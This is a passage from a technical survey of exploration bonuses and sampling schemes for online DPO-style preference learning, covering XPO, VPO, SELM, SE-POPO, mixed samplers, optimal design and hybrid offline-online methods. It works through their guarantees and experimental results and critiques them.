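Suppose β = 0.01 and α = 0.001 in the two-response problem. Both responses in the first round come from the reference and are almost certainly the ordinary one, so the DPO loss doesn't favour either the reference or the optimum. The log-probability of the ordinary response is about 0 under the reference and −37.5 under the optimum, so the bonus term is 0.0375 lower for the optimum. This difference leads XPO to choose the optimum and sample the good response in the second round.

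A single label can still mislead the learner. With a reward gap of ½, annotators prefer the good response only 62% of the time. If they prefer the ordinary response, the optimum's DPO loss exceeds the reference's by 0.28, and XPO returns to the reference. But the optimum's advantage from the bonus grows by 0.0375 each round. After the eighth round it exceeds the difference in loss, and XPO tries the good response again in the ninth.

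A larger α would make the policy explore sooner, but it would also make the policy keep trying bad responses after the labels had ranked them lower. Both the bonus and the DPO loss grow with the number of rounds, so a fixed α leaves a permanent bias. XPO's theorem therefore uses a smaller α for longer runs.

### Why this is a form of optimism

Reinforcement learning researchers call the underlying principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner acts on the most favourable hypothesis that fits its data, which leads to a high reward if the hypothesis is right and to labels that reveal the error if it is wrong. Most versions need an explicit estimate of uncertainty, which is very hard to obtain for a large neural network.

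XPO avoids this by using DPO's link between policies and rewards. For the optimal policy and every response y,

β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r\*(x,y) − V\*(x),

where V\*(x) = β log Z(x) is the highest value that the objective J can reach on prompt x. Any other policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so it also implies a value, equal to that reward minus β log(π/π_ref).

Preference labels determine only differences between rewards, so the learner can fix the reward level of the reference policy's responses. With that level fixed, a policy that gives those responses a lower probability implies a higher value, because it implies that other responses have higher rewards. In the two-response problem, with the ordinary response's reward held at 0.5, the reference policy implies a value of 0.5 and the optimal policy implies 0.5 + 0.01 × 37.5 = 0.875. Minimizing log π on the reference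 policy's responses therefore selects the more optimistic of the policies that fit the labels.

### Where the shortfall comes from

The same identity gives the central step of XPO's proof. J(π) is the average of r\* − β log(π/π_ref) over the responses of π. For π\*, the corresponding quantity equals V\* on every single response, so averaging it over the reference's responses also gives J(π\*). Subtracting the two averages, then adding and subtracting β log π(ỹ|x), gives

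J(π\*) − J(π) = β · E[ log π(ỹ|x) − log π\*(ỹ|x) ] + E[ Δ(y, ỹ) ],

with y drawn from π and ỹ from the reference. Here Δ(y, ỹ) is the error in the policy's implicit reward difference between y and ỹ.

A learner stuck at the reference has a prediction error of zero on average, because y and ỹ come from the same distribution. Its entire shortfall of 0.375 at β = 0.01 comes from the log-probability term, which its labels do not correct. XPO's bonus acts directly on that term. Since π\* is also a candidate, XPO can choose a policy with a higher log π(ỹ|x) than π\* only if that policy happens to fit the noisy labels better.

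The prediction error concerns pairs with one response from the policy and one from the reference, so XPO labels such pairs. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent exploration at small β, even when the reference has good coverage. However, the policy responses labelled by any given round come from earlier policies. A new policy may favour responses that those policies rarely gave, and its predictions for those responses may be wrong. The proof therefore needs a limit on how often this can happen.

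### Coverability

Coverability provides that limit. For a class Π of policies, it is

C_cov = min over μ of max over π and y of π(y|x)/μ(y|x),

where μ can be any distribution over responses. The learner doesn't need to know μ or sample from it. The best μ gives each response a share proportional to the highest probability that any policy in Π gives it, and C_cov equals the sum of those highest probabilities. (With several prompts, this sum is averaged over them.)

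In the two-response problem, the reference almost always gives the ordinary response and the optimum almost always gives the good one, so C_cov is about 2. A good source of data for this class therefore exists, but the reference is a very poor one, because the largest ratio between the optimum and the reference is about 268,000 at β = 0.01.

In the proof, a response counts as under-tried until the probabilities that earlier policies gave it add up to C_cov · μ(y|x). Over the whole run, the probabilities that the policies give to under-tried responses add up to at most 2·C_cov. Once a response reaches that threshold, past labels constrain the predictions about it.

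### The guarantee and its limits

The theorem (Theorem 3.1) assumes that Π is finite and contains π\*, that total rewards lie between 0 and R, and that no policy's implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) exceeds V in absolute value. With a suitable α, XPO's final policy π̂ satisfies, with probability 1 − δ after T comparisons,

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≲ (V + R) · e^(2R) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T ).

The bound has no factor of exp(1/β), so it remains useful when β is small and the reference covers the optimum badly, but its constants are large. If the hidden constant is 1, the bound guarantees a shortfall below 1/8 in the two-response problem only after about 100 million comparisons, even though XPO first samples the good response in the second round. The number of rounds for which online DPO provably fails exceeds 100 million only when β is below about 0.0065.

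The number of comparisons needed grows with e^(4R), where R is the range of the reward, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at large reward gaps. This factor is about 55 when R is 1 and about 485 million when R is 5.

The result assumes that the policy class Π is finite and contains π\*. Finiteness is mostly a convenience, since standard arguments extend the result to infinite classes. Assuming that Π contains π\* is stronger but common in this field. Coverability, C_cov, may be large for language models. If a network can learn to give almost any one of a billion answers to a prompt nearly every time, its C_cov is close to a billion. Xie and colleagues expect much smaller values when the policies in the class are highly correlated or spread their probability widely, but they don't estimate C_cov for a real model.

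The theorem assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum in every round. The bonus makes the objective non-convex, even for simple log-linear policies, and Xie and colleagues expect the optimization to become harder as β shrinks. In the two-response problem, an exact minimizer goes directly to the optimum, but gradient descent from the reference would hardly move. The average of log π over the reference's responses is highest when π equals π_ref, so the expected gradient of the bonus is zero at the start of training. If all the sampled responses are the ordinary one, the gradient on the log-odds is α times the probability of the good response, or about four billionths per sample in the example.

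### The same bonus from two other groups

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, derived almost the same loss from a separate reward model. Their method, VPO, picks the reward function r that minimizes

(loss on the labels) − α · J\*(r),

where J\*(r) is the highest value of the KL-regularized objective that any policy could reach if r were true. To fix the reward level, they require the average reward to be zero under a chosen calibration policy. J\*(r) then equals −β times the average of log(π_r/π_ref) over the calibration policy's responses, where π_r is the optimal policy for r. When the calibration policy is the reference, this is XPO's bonus up to a constant.

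Reversing the sign of the log-probability bonus makes the learner pessimistic instead of exploratory, which suits a fixed dataset. Minimizing the loss then raises the probability of the calibration policy's responses. If those are the preferred responses in the dataset, the method closely resembles DPO with a supervised fine-tuning term.

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a reward function that fits the labels and gives its best response the largest possible advantage over the reference policy's responses. The paper's method, SELM, also adds a term to the DPO loss, log π on the reference policy's responses. In practice, SELM replaces the reference with the latest policy after every round. In each round, a small ranking model compares a new response with the two already in the dataset, and SELM trains on the best and worst of the three.

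| Method | Source of pairs in the theory | Main condition | Exponential factor in the error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | one from the policy, one from the reference | finite C_cov | e^(2R) |
| VPO | both from the policy | rewards linear in features, with parameters of length at most C | e^(2C + C/β) |
| SELM | as in XPO, for a variant of the tested algorithm | log(π/π_ref) at most R_max in size | e^(R_max) |

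VPO's total regret grows as √T, but its constant depends exponentially on 1/β, which XPO avoids. With C = 1 and β = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.6 billion. Zhang and colleagues added a guarantee for SELM in a later version and credit it to XPO's proof technique. The guarantee is weaker than it looks because their R_max bounds the log-ratio itself, whereas XPO bounds the log-ratio multiplied by β. In the two-response problem at β = 0.01, the log-ratio reaches 37.5, which gives a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁶.

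Zhang and colleagues also claim that their bonus explores selectively, while DPO favours unseen responses indiscriminately. They support this with Theorem 5.1, which shows that the bonus lowers the probability of responses from π_min, the policy that minimizes the implicit reward under a KL penalty. But solving the formula for π_min gives exactly π_ref, whatever the implicit reward, so the theorem only restates that the bonus lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses. Whether the freed probability goes to good responses or bad ones still depends on how the network generalizes.

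### Whether the bonus reaches untried responses

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) challenges these methods more directly. It proves that the existing formulation, which it attributes to VPO and SELM, can fail to be optimistic under a KL penalty. The failure also occurs under a wider family of penalties, the α-divergences.

A short calculation with VPO's bonus shows how a KL penalty can have this effect. Suppose the reward model slightly raises its estimate for one response y and leaves the others unchanged. Without calibration, J\*(r) rises in proportion to π_r(y|x), the probability that the current optimal policy gives y. Early in training, π_r is close to the reference. A small update therefore increases the bonus most when it raises the reward of a response the reference often gives, and barely increases it for a response the reference gives once in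 a million samples. Sampling then stays near the reference, although the bonus is meant to encourage exploration.

Calibrating on the reference's responses only partly solves the problem. The bonus for raising the estimate of y becomes proportional to π_r(y|x) − π_ref(y|x), which is zero for every response at the start of training. Later, the bonus favours responses whose probability has already risen, whether or not their rewards are still uncertain. This does not contradict XPO's theorem, because exact minimization over a small class can still find a distant optimistic policy, but it casts doubt on whether a few thousand gradient steps would find one.

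### Exploring by win rate

In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) address the factor that grows exponentially with the reward range. They trace it to the choice of which policy's responses new ones are compared with. Suppose the current policy's response is 8 reward points better than the reference's, and a new response is 9 points better. Annotators would prefer the current policy's response to the reference's 99.97% of the time and the new response to the reference's 99.99% of the time, a difference of about two comparisons in 10,000. But they would prefer the new response to the current policy's 73% of the time.

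XPO's pairing has this weakness because the reference policy becomes a poorer comparison as the trained policy improves. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, instead updates the comparison policy at intervals. It runs in blocks of many rounds. Within a block, one response in each pair comes from the changing policy and the other from a fixed sampler. The average of that block's policies then becomes the sampler for the next block.

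They also replace the value bonus with a predicted win rate. The learner maximizes its fit to the labels plus

α · E[ σ( β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − β log( π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x) ) ) ],

with y drawn from the policy and y′ from the sampler. This is the win rate that the policy's own implicit reward predicts against the sampler. It can't exceed 1, so the learner gains little by imagining enormous rewards.

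The proof relies on Lemma 4.1, which converts win rates to rewards. If y is at most one reward point better than y′, its reward falls short of the best response's by at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate against y′. The sampler can be weak at the start. The best policy would win nearly every comparison against a weak sampler, so a policy that almost matches that win rate must also beat the sampler by a clear margin. Each block therefore raises the sampler's reward by a constant amount, and after about R blocks the sampler is close enough to the best response for the lemma to apply.

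The resulting number of comparisons (Theorem 4.5) is of the order of

d · R⁷ · log(|𝓡|/δ) / ε²,

where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions and d the number of features. For R = 5, the factor R⁷ is about 78,000. Xie and colleagues had described exponential dependence on R as an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model, so this was a substantial theoretical advance.

The main theorem depends on strong assumptions of its own. Win probabilities must be linear in the features, although an appendix extends the result to more general models. β must shrink faster than 1/√T, which means far below 0.01 for blocks of 10,000 rounds. The KL divergence between the best policy and the reference must also be moderate, which excludes the hardest cases of a missing response.

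The version that Chen and colleagues tested is closer to XPO. Calculating the full bonus requires fresh samples from the policy during each update, which was too slow with their software and hardware. Reweighting old samples gave very poor results. They therefore dropped the policy's own term and kept only σ(−β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x))). Like XPO's bonus, this lowers the probability of the sampler's responses, but the incentive fades as their probability falls. They prove that the change does little harm in theory when β is very small.

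### What the bonuses changed in training

In 2024, Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, using Dong and colleagues' pipeline with two responses per prompt. The DPO baseline used the same settings without the exploration bonus. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, scores on Arena-Hard, and accuracy on GSM8K math problems.

| Round | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, XPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, XPO | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, XPO |
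|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.27 | 22.14 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 77.79 | 76.57 |
| 2 | 23.68 | 24.65 | 20.1 | 23.2 | 72.10 | 75.51 |
| 3 | 27.33 | 29.35 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 72.93 | 75.97 |

XPO starts slightly behind and finishes ahead on all three, as one would expect if early exploration helps later. But Xie and colleagues warn that retraining with a different random seed can change the chat win rates by 3 to 4 points. The final gaps are only 2.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.3 on Arena-Hard, so one run of each method can't establish an advantage.

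The test also differed from the algorithm in the theorem. Both responses came from the current policy, which the paper warns about when β is small, although β was 0.1 here. The bonus's weight, α, was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. At the start of training, the DPO loss pushes on the log-probability of a preferred response with a weight of β/2, or 0.05, which is 5,000 times the first-round α. The two weights become equal only on pairs whose implicit rewards differ by about 9. A bonus this small could still matter late in a round, when most pairs fit well, but the experiment doesn't show whether the policy sampled anything that DPO would have missed.

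Comparisons from the other papers help to put the gain in context. All scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds.

| Source | Starting model | Bonus | Iterative DPO | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | XPO | 27.33 | 29.35 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | SELM | 22.19 | 24.25 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SELM | 33.17 | 34.67 |
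| Mei and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | VPO | 22.19 | 22.15 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | XPO | 36.10 | 38.23 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | SE-POPO | 36.10 | 40.12 |

Most of the gains are close to 2 points, and this consistency is better evidence than any single run. The most convincing gain is XPO's 2.1 points in Chen and colleagues' experiment, because they ran XPO as a competing method and had no reason to favour it over their own. On MT-Bench, however, the same XPO model scored 8.21, slightly below DPO's 8.28.

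The two Zephyr results weaken the case for the bonus. Mei and colleagues followed SELM's training recipe, took their DPO scores from the SELM paper, and used a bonus of nearly the same form, but it brought no gain on AlpacaEval 2. SELM itself was no better than DPO in the first two Zephyr rounds and pulled ahead only in the third. Zhang and colleagues found that a small α of 0.0001 gave results much like plain DPO, while a large α made the policy too optimistic to learn well. A developer would have to tune α, and part of the gain may come from this tuning.

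VPO's clearest successes came in simpler settings. In simulated problems with 10 or 50 possible responses, its regret was slightly higher than that of a learner without a bonus during the first 100 rounds, but lower in the long run. Those problems used β = 1 and β = 5, where the KL penalty already keeps every response likely enough to be sampled, as in Wu and colleagues' simulations. On TL;DR summaries, with a small PaLM 2 model as the policy, VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's during training but ended higher.

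Chen and colleagues argue that the most relevant test uses the same judge in training and evaluation, because developers normally want to satisfy the people or model that supplied the labels. On held-out prompts judged by the training reward model, the win rates were 72.4% for DPO, 73.0% for XPO and 73.3% for SE-POPO, so exploration gained less than one percentage point. The difference was larger on AlpacaEval 2, which used a judge that was not involved in training. Both bonuses also made answers about 4% longer than DPO's, which the paper attributes to the push against the sampler's log-probabilities, though the AlpacaEval scores correct for length.

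Changing the opponent had a somewhat larger effect in the same study. Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO without a bonus. After three rounds, the model's win rate against the starting model was 91.2% when both responses in each pair came from the current policy and 89.4% when one came from the reference. They also report that the distribution of rewards changed little between the second and third rounds with the reference as opponent, and more when both responses came from the current policy. The average rewards in their table show the opposite pattern, apparently because the two third-round figures are swapped. If so, the results support their objection to XPO's pairing when the policy has already moved well beyond the reference. They do not test the case XPO was designed for, where the current policy never produces the good response.

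## Mixing data sources by design

Developers can keep the ordinary DPO loss and change where the pairs come from instead of adding a bonus. With enough labels on every response, any source of pairs leads to the same optimum, so one response in each pair can come from the reference policy, as in XPO, or from another source. Some researchers argue that a well-chosen mixture of sources matters more than whether all the data are on-policy.

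### Sampling the pairs that DPO corrects too slowly

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, examine how the source of pairs affects the speed of gradient descent on the DPO loss. They consider a single prompt with A possible responses, rewards between 0 and 1, and a separate parameter for each response. For any two responses, δ is the true reward gap minus the implicit reward gap, and training is complete when δ is zero for every pair.

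A labelled pair changes the policy in proportion to the error in the predicted win probability, which is roughly the error in the predicted reward gap, δ, times the slope of the sigmoid. The slope is 0.25 when the rewards are equal and 0.197 when they differ by 1. So if the sampler picks every response equally often, gradient descent corrects errors in large reward gaps more slowly than errors in small ones, and no single learning rate suits all pairs.

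Shi and colleagues compensate by sampling each pair with a probability proportional to one over the slope at its reward gap z:

1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z).

All the errors then shrink at the same rate, and with the right learning rate a single step reduces δ to a remainder of order δ². The formula also shows how to build the sampler. The 2 corresponds to pairs of uniformly drawn responses. The exponential terms correspond to pairs with one response drawn in proportion to e^r and the other to e^(−r), so these pairs tend to compare a better response with a worse one. DPO-Mix-R combines the two kinds of pairs using the true rewards r, which a learner doesn't know. DPO-Mix-P uses the policy's current implicit rewards instead.

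After T steps, the largest error is at most

- 0.588^T with uniform sampling,
- 0.5^(2^T − 1) with DPO-Mix-R,
- 0.611^(2^T − 1) with DPO-Mix-P.

The first rate is called linear because each step adds about the same number of correct digits. (The exponential convergence over rounds that Kim and colleagues prove is linear in this sense.) The other two rates are quadratic because each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits. Uniform sampling can't do better than a linear rate in general, and the proof uses an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, ⅓ and 1. The table shows the results for that example, starting from a uniform reference.

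| Steps | Largest error, uniform sampling | Largest error, DPO-Mix-P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.0095 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 0.0016 | 0.00000007 |

The first step is the same for both because all the implicit rewards start at zero, which makes the mixed sampler uniform too.

### Why these rates don't count labels

The table assumes exact gradients, as if annotators had already compared every pair of responses an unlimited number of times. The rates therefore measure how many updates a learner needs, not how many comparisons it must collect.

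Shi and colleagues also analyse noisy gradients. They assume that the gradient estimate is correct on average and that its noise, divided by βA, has a scale s below 1/576. With either mixed sampler, the typical error is below 14s after about log₂(1/s) steps. When s is close to 1/576, the bound is about 0.024 after about nine steps. For DPO-Mix-P, the guarantee requires discarding some of the pairs whose implicit rewards differ by more than 1.

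With 20 possible responses, reducing the noise to that level would take about 13 million labels for the first step alone. The advantage over uniform sampling is also unproven in this setting, because the paper leaves the rate of uniform sampling with noisy gradients as an open problem.

A more basic difficulty is that uniform sampling makes no sense for text, because nearly every possible string is gibberish. The analysis assumes a list of responses short enough to sample uniformly, so it doesn't address how to find a good response that the model rarely produces.

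### Approximating the samplers with two sets of logits

For language models, Shi and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with one based on the current policy. They rely on the same bound on the policy's shortfall as HyPO's proof. Under this bound, errors matter little on responses that neither π\* nor the current policy produces.

The practical sampler mixes two kinds of pairs. In the first, both responses come from the current policy π. In the second, they come from

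π^(3/2) · π_ref^(−1/2) and π^(1/2) · π_ref^(1/2),

each rescaled to add up to one. The first distribution goes further in the direction that training has already taken, and the second goes halfway back to the reference. For example, if there are two responses and training has raised the probability of one from 30% to 60%, the first distribution gives it 74% and the second 45%.

Nobody can compute these products for every possible text, so the method, called logit mixing, works one token at a time. It adds the two models' log-probabilities with weights of 3/2 and −1/2 (or 1/2 and 1/2) and samples the next token from the result. This only approximates the intended distribution over whole responses, because the rescaling at each token doesn't account for what might follow. It also requires running both models during generation.

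The same framework offers an explanation for some older methods. Pairing the best and worst of several samples, as Dong and colleagues did, approximates the exponential part of DPO-Mix-R. Pairing a response from the policy with one from the reference, as in the hybrid algorithm of *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, corresponds to the exponential part of DPO-Mix-P.

### How much the mixture gained

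The language-model experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on safety prompts and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on general prompts, with 10,000 training prompts each. A reward model supplied a preference probability for every pair. The table gives win rates against the starting model on test prompts after three rounds, with standard deviations over three seeds.

| Source of pairs | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
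|---|---|---|
| Reference only (vanilla DPO) | 73.3% (0.5) | 79.0% (0.9) |
| Current policy only | 78.3% (0.2) | 83.5% (0.9) |
| One from the policy, one from the reference | 78.7% (0.2) | 82.1% (1.3) |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% (0.8) | 84.4% (1.7) |

The paper's headline gains over vanilla DPO are 7.4 points on Safe-RLHF and 5.4 on Iterative-Prompt. Most of that improvement comes from switching to on-policy samples, which adds 5.0 and 4.5 points respectively. The mixed sampler adds another 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF but only 0.9 on Iterative-Prompt, which is well within the spread across seeds. These results suggest that not every response has to come from the current policy, since pairs with one response from the reference policy did about as well as fully on-policy pairs on Safe-RLHF. They don't support the stronger claim that the choice of mixture matters more than being on-policy.

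Shi and colleagues used the same reward model to label the pairs and judge the win rates, and they acknowledge that they lacked the resources to run standard benchmarks. Their formula for the mixing weights puts the share of extrapolated pairs at about 96% for Safe-RLHF and 61% for Iterative-Prompt, but they report using 70% and 100%, so they appear to have mixed up the two datasets. If the reported settings are right, the Iterative-Prompt run had no ordinary on-policy pairs.

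### Choosing informative responses before training

The samplers above still depend on which responses the two models are likely to generate. Kim and colleagues propose a source of pairs without this dependence, based on optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics for choosing which measurements to take before any results are known.

In a linear model, if M is the average of ψψᵀ over the measured feature vectors ψ, the variance of the prediction for an item with features ψ is proportional to ψᵀM⁻¹ψ. A G-optimal design is the choice of measurements that minimizes the largest of these variances. By a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, the smallest achievable maximum of ψᵀM⁻¹ψ is d, the number of features, however many items there are.

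Comparisons need a small change, because any feature value that all the responses to a prompt share cancels out of the labels. The design therefore subtracts the average features of its own responses to the prompt and uses the covariance V in place of M. For a single prompt, it minimizes the largest value of

(φ(y) − φ̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (φ(y) − φ̄),

where φ̄ is the average, and the minimum is again d.

Suppose three responses to a prompt have features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the reference produces them 98%, 1% and 1% of the time. With pairs from the reference, the largest value is 99. The optimal design samples each response a third of the time, which lowers the largest value to 2. The next table shows the effect on the estimated reward gap between the two rare responses after 1,000 comparisons, assuming the true rewards are nearly equal.

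| Source of pairs | Standard error of the reward gap |
|---|---|
| Reference | 0.63 |
| Optimal design | 0.11 |
| Half reference, half design | 0.15 |

Drawing half the data from the design brings most of the benefit. Only about 40 of the 1,000 reference pairs contain two different responses, compared with about 667 of the 1,000 design pairs.

A fourth response with features (½, ½) would have a value of only 0.5 under the design, so the design can give it zero weight. Its reward would be halfway between those of the two rare responses, so labels on those two determine it. A design can therefore cover a large set of responses by sampling only a few, provided the reward is linear in the features.

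### Why two rounds are enough

When there are many prompts, the researcher must also choose which ones to use, because responses vary more on some than on others. Kim and colleagues first compute the best distribution over responses for each prompt and centre the features on their average under that distribution. They then compute a second design over all prompts and responses together, and keep only its distribution over prompts. Combining this with the response distributions from the first step gives a design whose largest variance is at most d². It is an open question whether a better choice of prompts could reduce this to the order of d.

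Training then takes two rounds of ordinary DPO. In each round, half the data come from the current policy and half from the design. If β is proportional to 1/R and the target error ε is at most about 1/d, each round needs on the order of

d·R²/ε²

comparisons, leaving out logarithms.

In the first round, the design half reduces the average error to about ε on the design's own responses. Because the design's largest variance is d², the error on any other response is at most about d·ε, which is no more than 1. The resulting policy therefore gives every response a probability within a constant factor of its probability under the optimal policy. In the second round, samples from this policy cover the optimal policy well, and their labels reduce the average error to ε on the responses that the optimal policy would give. A design alone would guarantee only d·ε on those responses.

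The coverage constant doesn't appear in the formula, so with d = 10, R = 9, ε = 0.1 and all hidden constants set to one, each round takes 81,000 comparisons however well the reference covers the optimum. The guarantee for purely on-policy sampling requires a first batch whose size is proportional to the coverage constant. The hybrid algorithm from 2023 also avoids that constant, but it needs roughly d rounds and a new exploration policy after each one.

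The obstacle is computing the design, which requires a separate distribution over responses for every prompt. Standard algorithms build each distribution by repeatedly finding the response with the largest remaining variance, but no one can search all possible texts for it. A developer could search a pool of sampled candidates instead, but the pool might not contain the most informative response. Kim and colleagues leave open whether some structure in the features could remove the need to compute a distribution for each prompt. Annotators may also be unable to sensibly compare the responses that differ most in their features. The paper's summarization and chat experiments did not use the design.

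### Adding an existing dataset to online exploration

Many developers already have a large labelled dataset, which can serve as the fixed part of a mixture. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, add such a dataset to XPO. Their method is called HPO and is easily confused with HyPO, because both names stand for Hybrid Preference Optimization. HyPO collects no new labels, whereas HPO collects them throughout training and uses the old ones to reduce how many it needs. (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu published a third method with the same name in 2024.)

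Each round of HPO collects one new comparison between a response from the current policy and one from a second sampling policy. It then draws γ pairs at random from the old dataset and minimizes the DPO loss on old and new pairs together, plus XPO's bonus. With γ = 0, the method reduces to XPO. A large γ ties the policy more closely to the old data and can hinder exploration.

The main claim concerns rewards that are linear in d features. Let d_hyb be the number of independent directions in feature space that the old pairs hardly cover. With γ proportional to the number of new comparisons T, Bose and colleagues state that the final policy's shortfall is at most of the order of

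R · e^(2R) · √( d · d_hyb / T ),

where R is the range of the reward. They also prove that any method using only old or only new labels has a shortfall of at least the order of √(d²/T) on some problem, where T counts whichever labels it uses. Old data would therefore help whenever d_hyb is clearly smaller than d. If the old pairs covered 90 of 100 directions, HPO would need about a tenth as many new comparisons. The old responses wouldn't have to be good, or even similar to the optimal policy's, because comparisons between poor responses also show how the features affect the reward.

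However, the printed proof doesn't establish this rate. It bounds the difficulty of exploration by a sum over all d directions of

log( 1 + 4T/(γλ) ),

where λ measures how well the old pairs cover a direction. The proof then drops the terms for well-covered directions, although these are not close to zero when γ is proportional to T. Take the example with 90 covered directions, T = 10,000, γ = T and implicit rewards of size at most 1. Even if the old data cover the 90 directions as well as the feature bound allows, the sum falls by only about half. The theorem also multiplies the sum by 1 + γ/T, which is 2 here and cancels nearly all of that gain. A smaller γ would save about a quarter of the new comparisons. The intuition that old labels can replace new ones is still reasonable, but this argument supports a much smaller saving than the stated formula.

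Bose and colleagues tested HPO only in a simulation with 500 responses and 100 features, where HPO started with 500 old pairs from the reference policy. With the same total number of labels, including the old ones, HPO came closer to the optimum than the purely online and purely offline methods. Including the old labels makes the comparison fair, but the simulated reward was exactly linear in known features, which is the case where old labels carry over most easily.

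### Choosing which prompts to sample again

Another way to use an old dataset is to collect new responses only for prompts where the old pair seems insufficient. MetaAPO, from *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), does this. For each old pair, it computes log σ of the policy's implicit reward gap, a score that is close to zero if the policy already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. A small neural network turns the score into a weight w between 0 and 1.

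With probability 1 − w, the policy writes eight new responses to that prompt, and a reward model picks the best and the worst. Training then minimizes

w · (DPO loss on the old pair) + (1 − w) · (DPO loss on the new pair).

The method trains each round only on the prompts it selects. Every eight steps, it updates the small network to lower the same weighted loss, so the network learns to favour whichever pair has the lower loss. Yang and colleagues interpret a better score on the new pair as potential gain from online sampling. This is debatable, because a low loss also means the policy already ranks the pair as the label does and has less to learn from it.

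The paper reports a 42% reduction in online annotation costs, meaning that MetaAPO generated and labelled new responses for about 58% of the prompts, while standard online DPO does so for all of them. A reward model supplied all the new labels, so MetaAPO saved computation rather than human work. In the main experiments, the reward model had been trained on the UltraFeedback comparisons that served as the old dataset, so its labels contained no new information about preferences.

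The following results are for a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The variants keep the rest of MetaAPO unchanged.

| Method | Share of prompts sampled again | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 100% | 39.98% | 38.0% |
| MetaAPO | 58.4% | 43.21% | 43.9% |
| Random half of the prompts | 50.0% | 38.53% | 37.3% |
| Prompts below a fixed score | 53.3% | 42.92% | 40.7% |
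| All prompts | 100% | 42.04% | 40.2% |
| Equal weights on old and new pairs | 67.1% | 37.70% | 39.2% |

Choosing prompts by their score clearly beats choosing them at random. The learned rule adds less. A fixed threshold is 0.3 points behind on AlpacaEval 2 and uses slightly fewer new samples, although the gap on Arena-Hard is 3.2 points. The weights in the loss matter more, since equal weights lower the AlpacaEval 2 score by 5.5 points. The smaller differences are hard to interpret without a reported spread across seeds.

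MetaAPO and the online DPO baseline also differ in more than their choice of prompts. Yang and colleagues updated the reference model after every round for online DPO but kept the original one for MetaAPO. This difference may account for part of the 3.2-point gap on AlpacaEval 2. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the gap was only 1.0 point.

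## How many fresh comparisons the theory requires

The guarantees for different methods are hard to compare because they measure error differently. Kim and colleagues bound the distance between the learned parameter and θ\*, while Xie and colleagues bound the shortfall in the objective J. An exact identity connects the two. The reward equals β log(π\*/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, and substituting this into J gives

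J(π\*) − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The KL divergence is at most the squared parameter distance, so a distance of 0.1 at β = 0.2 guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.002.

Let ε be the shortfall in J. The offline lower bound, C divided by the squared distance, is then roughly βC/ε. So it grows as the inverse square of the distance but only as 1/ε in the shortfall, whereas XPO's bound grows as 1/ε². At ε = 0.002, 1/ε is 500 and 1/ε² is 250,000.

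### How the KL penalty changes the rate

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, trace the faster rate to the KL penalty. Earlier analyses bounded the shortfall by the average error in the learned reward and so required about 1/ε² comparisons. Zhao and colleagues use the property that also gives greedy sampling its logarithmic regret, which is that the shortfall grows only with the square of the error:

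J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E[ Δ(x,y)² ],

where Δ is the error in the learned reward. The average is over the responses of a policy that is optimal for some mixture of the true and learned rewards. With n comparisons, the squared error falls as 1/n, so about 1/(βε) comparisons are enough if the data cover that policy well.

They also prove that no method can do better in general. For β below ¼ and ε below 1/256, every method needs, on some problem, at least on the order of 1/(βε) or 1/ε² comparisons, whichever is smaller. The first is smaller only when ε is below β, so by the identity above, the KL penalty saves labels only once the policy's KL divergence from the optimum is below 1. At β = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, the two figures are 20,000 and a million.

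Their algorithm collects data in two stages:

1. Collect comparisons of the reference policy's responses, fit a reward model and compute the KL-regularized policy for it.
2. Collect comparisons of that policy's responses, refit the reward model to both batches and compute the final policy.

The first batch depends on a coverage constant D². This is the largest squared reward error that a single response can have, relative to the average squared error on the reference's responses. (For comparisons, the definition ignores any error that all responses to a prompt share.) With about D²/β² comparisons, the reward error is at most β on every response. The intermediate policy then gives no response less than 1/e⁴ of the probability it has under the policy in the error bound, so the second batch covers what it needs to. The total is of the order of

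D²/β² + 1/(βε).

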